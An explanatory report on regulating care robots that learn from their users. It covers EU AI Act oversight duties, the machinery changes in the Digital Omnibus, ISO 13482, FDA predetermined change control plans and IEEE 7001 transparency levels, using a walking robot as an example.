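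Makers of high-risk systems will have to design them for human oversight. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine, which is close to overtrust. This may be the part of the Act most relevant to calibrated trust. But the supervisor of a therapy robot would often be the therapist, and the patient might not understand the robot's limits any better.

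The Omnibus largely removes high-risk AI in machinery from the AI Act and requires the Commission to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary from a German workplace safety body, notes that this change was made at short notice and was contentious for a long time.

The matching requirements must cover design for human oversight, quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. The list omits the AI Act's requirement that organisations using high-risk AI assign competent people to supervise it. Unless another law required training, the walking robot could therefore have a well-designed override that nobody in the care home had learned to use.

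A maker that sells one unit of a high-risk model before the duties begin can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting them. A companion robot with emotion recognition that first went on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market for years. This exemption ends if the design changes significantly, but learning built into the robot from the start probably would not count as such a change. Robots intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

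### The safety standard for care robots

ISO 13482, a voluntary international standard, gives engineers more practical detail than the legislation. The 2014 edition covers three kinds of personal care robot: mobile servants, physical assistants such as wearable supports, and robots that carry people. The maker has to identify hazards, design them out where possible, add protective measures for those that remain and warn users about the rest. The hazards include unstable robots, excessive force and collisions. The standard also covers safety functions such as emergency stops and limits on speed and workspace.

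It also deals with wrong decisions by the robot. A maker can reduce this risk by making the decisions more reliable or by limiting the harm a bad one can do. The walking robot's fixed speed limit is an example of the second approach. It would protect the woman even if the robot had confused her with a faster resident, though the pace might still be uncomfortable for her.

A revision of the standard is nearly finished. Its title will change from "personal care robots" to "service robots", according to *Robotics*, a page from the German standards institute DIN. The final draft was registered for formal approval in July 2025 and was still awaiting approval in June 2026, according to DPS, the Albanian standards body. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* describes a wider scope that includes commercial robots and sets requirements for physical contact with people. Medical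 robots are still excluded, so the standard might cover a robot that walks residents to therapy but would not cover one that delivers the therapy.

### Changes approved in advance in the United States

The US has no general pre-sale assessment of machinery like the EU's, so the rules for a care robot depend mainly on whether it is a medical device. Under federal law, a product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. Two robots with identical hardware can therefore fall under different rules if their makers advertise different purposes.

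The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a predetermined change control plan for devices that need its review. Congress wrote this into law in December 2022. The maker specifies future changes in its application and, once the FDA authorises the plan, can make them without applying again. Under the agency's guidance for AI, a plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

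A powered exoskeleton that helps someone walk after a spinal injury is a plausible candidate for such a plan. The maker might propose to retrain the software that times each step. The protocol would set out which data the maker would use, how accurate the new version had to be and what would happen if it failed the test. The maker could release the update if it passed, but would probably have to go back to the FDA to add stair climbing, which the plan did not mention.

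The guidance allows changes that differ between devices as well as uniform updates, so a plan could cover personalisation. Routine adjustments within a range that the FDA reviewed at the start may not need a plan. Similarly, under the AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn do not count as substantial modifications if the maker determined and documented them in advance.

Many care robots do not go through this process. A companion such as ElliQ, sold to relieve loneliness and encourage healthy habits, would normally either fall outside device regulation or count as a low-risk wellness product, for which the FDA chooses not to enforce device requirements. Simple eating aids for patients are devices in the lowest-risk class and usually need no review before sale. A sophisticated feeding arm might need review if its technology raised new safety questions. Robots outside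 device law are still subject to consumer protection and product safety rules, but no federal agency has to approve what they may learn.

### Five levels of transparency

A woman whose walking robot stays within its limits is fairly well protected from being dragged along at a dangerous speed. She may still have no idea why it was faster on Tuesday than on Monday. IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard that the engineering association IEEE approved in December 2021 and published in 2022, deals with this second problem. It defines levels of transparency for several groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. Level 0 means none. For users, the other five work roughly like this:

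| Level | What the user can get | Example with the walking robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Written information with typical situations | A leaflet explains that the robot learns her speed |
| 2 | The same kind of information in interactive form | She tries a simulated walk in which it speeds up |
| 3 | An explanation of what the robot has just done | She asks, "Why did you speed up?" |
| 4 | An explanation of what it would do in another situation | She asks, "What if I were tired?" |
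| 5 | Continuous explanation adapted to her needs | It tells her about the change in words she can follow |

The EU's general consumer rules guarantee something close to level 1. The Machinery Regulation requires essential safety information on paper for non-professional users. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026), a compromise text from June, would keep this information on paper or on the product, and specifically mentions older and disabled people. But a leaflet supplied with the robot can't include what the robot later learns about its user.

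Levels 3 and 4 would help her more, but only if she thinks to ask. If she blames her own legs for Tuesday's difficult walk, she has no reason to question the robot. At level 5 the robot would explain without being asked, though constant explanations could become tiring, and adapting them to her would require another user model. An explanation can also be wrong, as when FEAST's summary described a change that the software had not made.

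A maker could check whether the explanations worked by asking residents, before a walk, how fast they expected the robot to go and what would make it slow down. The FDA already expects usability tests for some devices, and these could include such questions. The EU's limits on learning do not require them, so a robot could comply with every limit and still surprise the person walking beside it.
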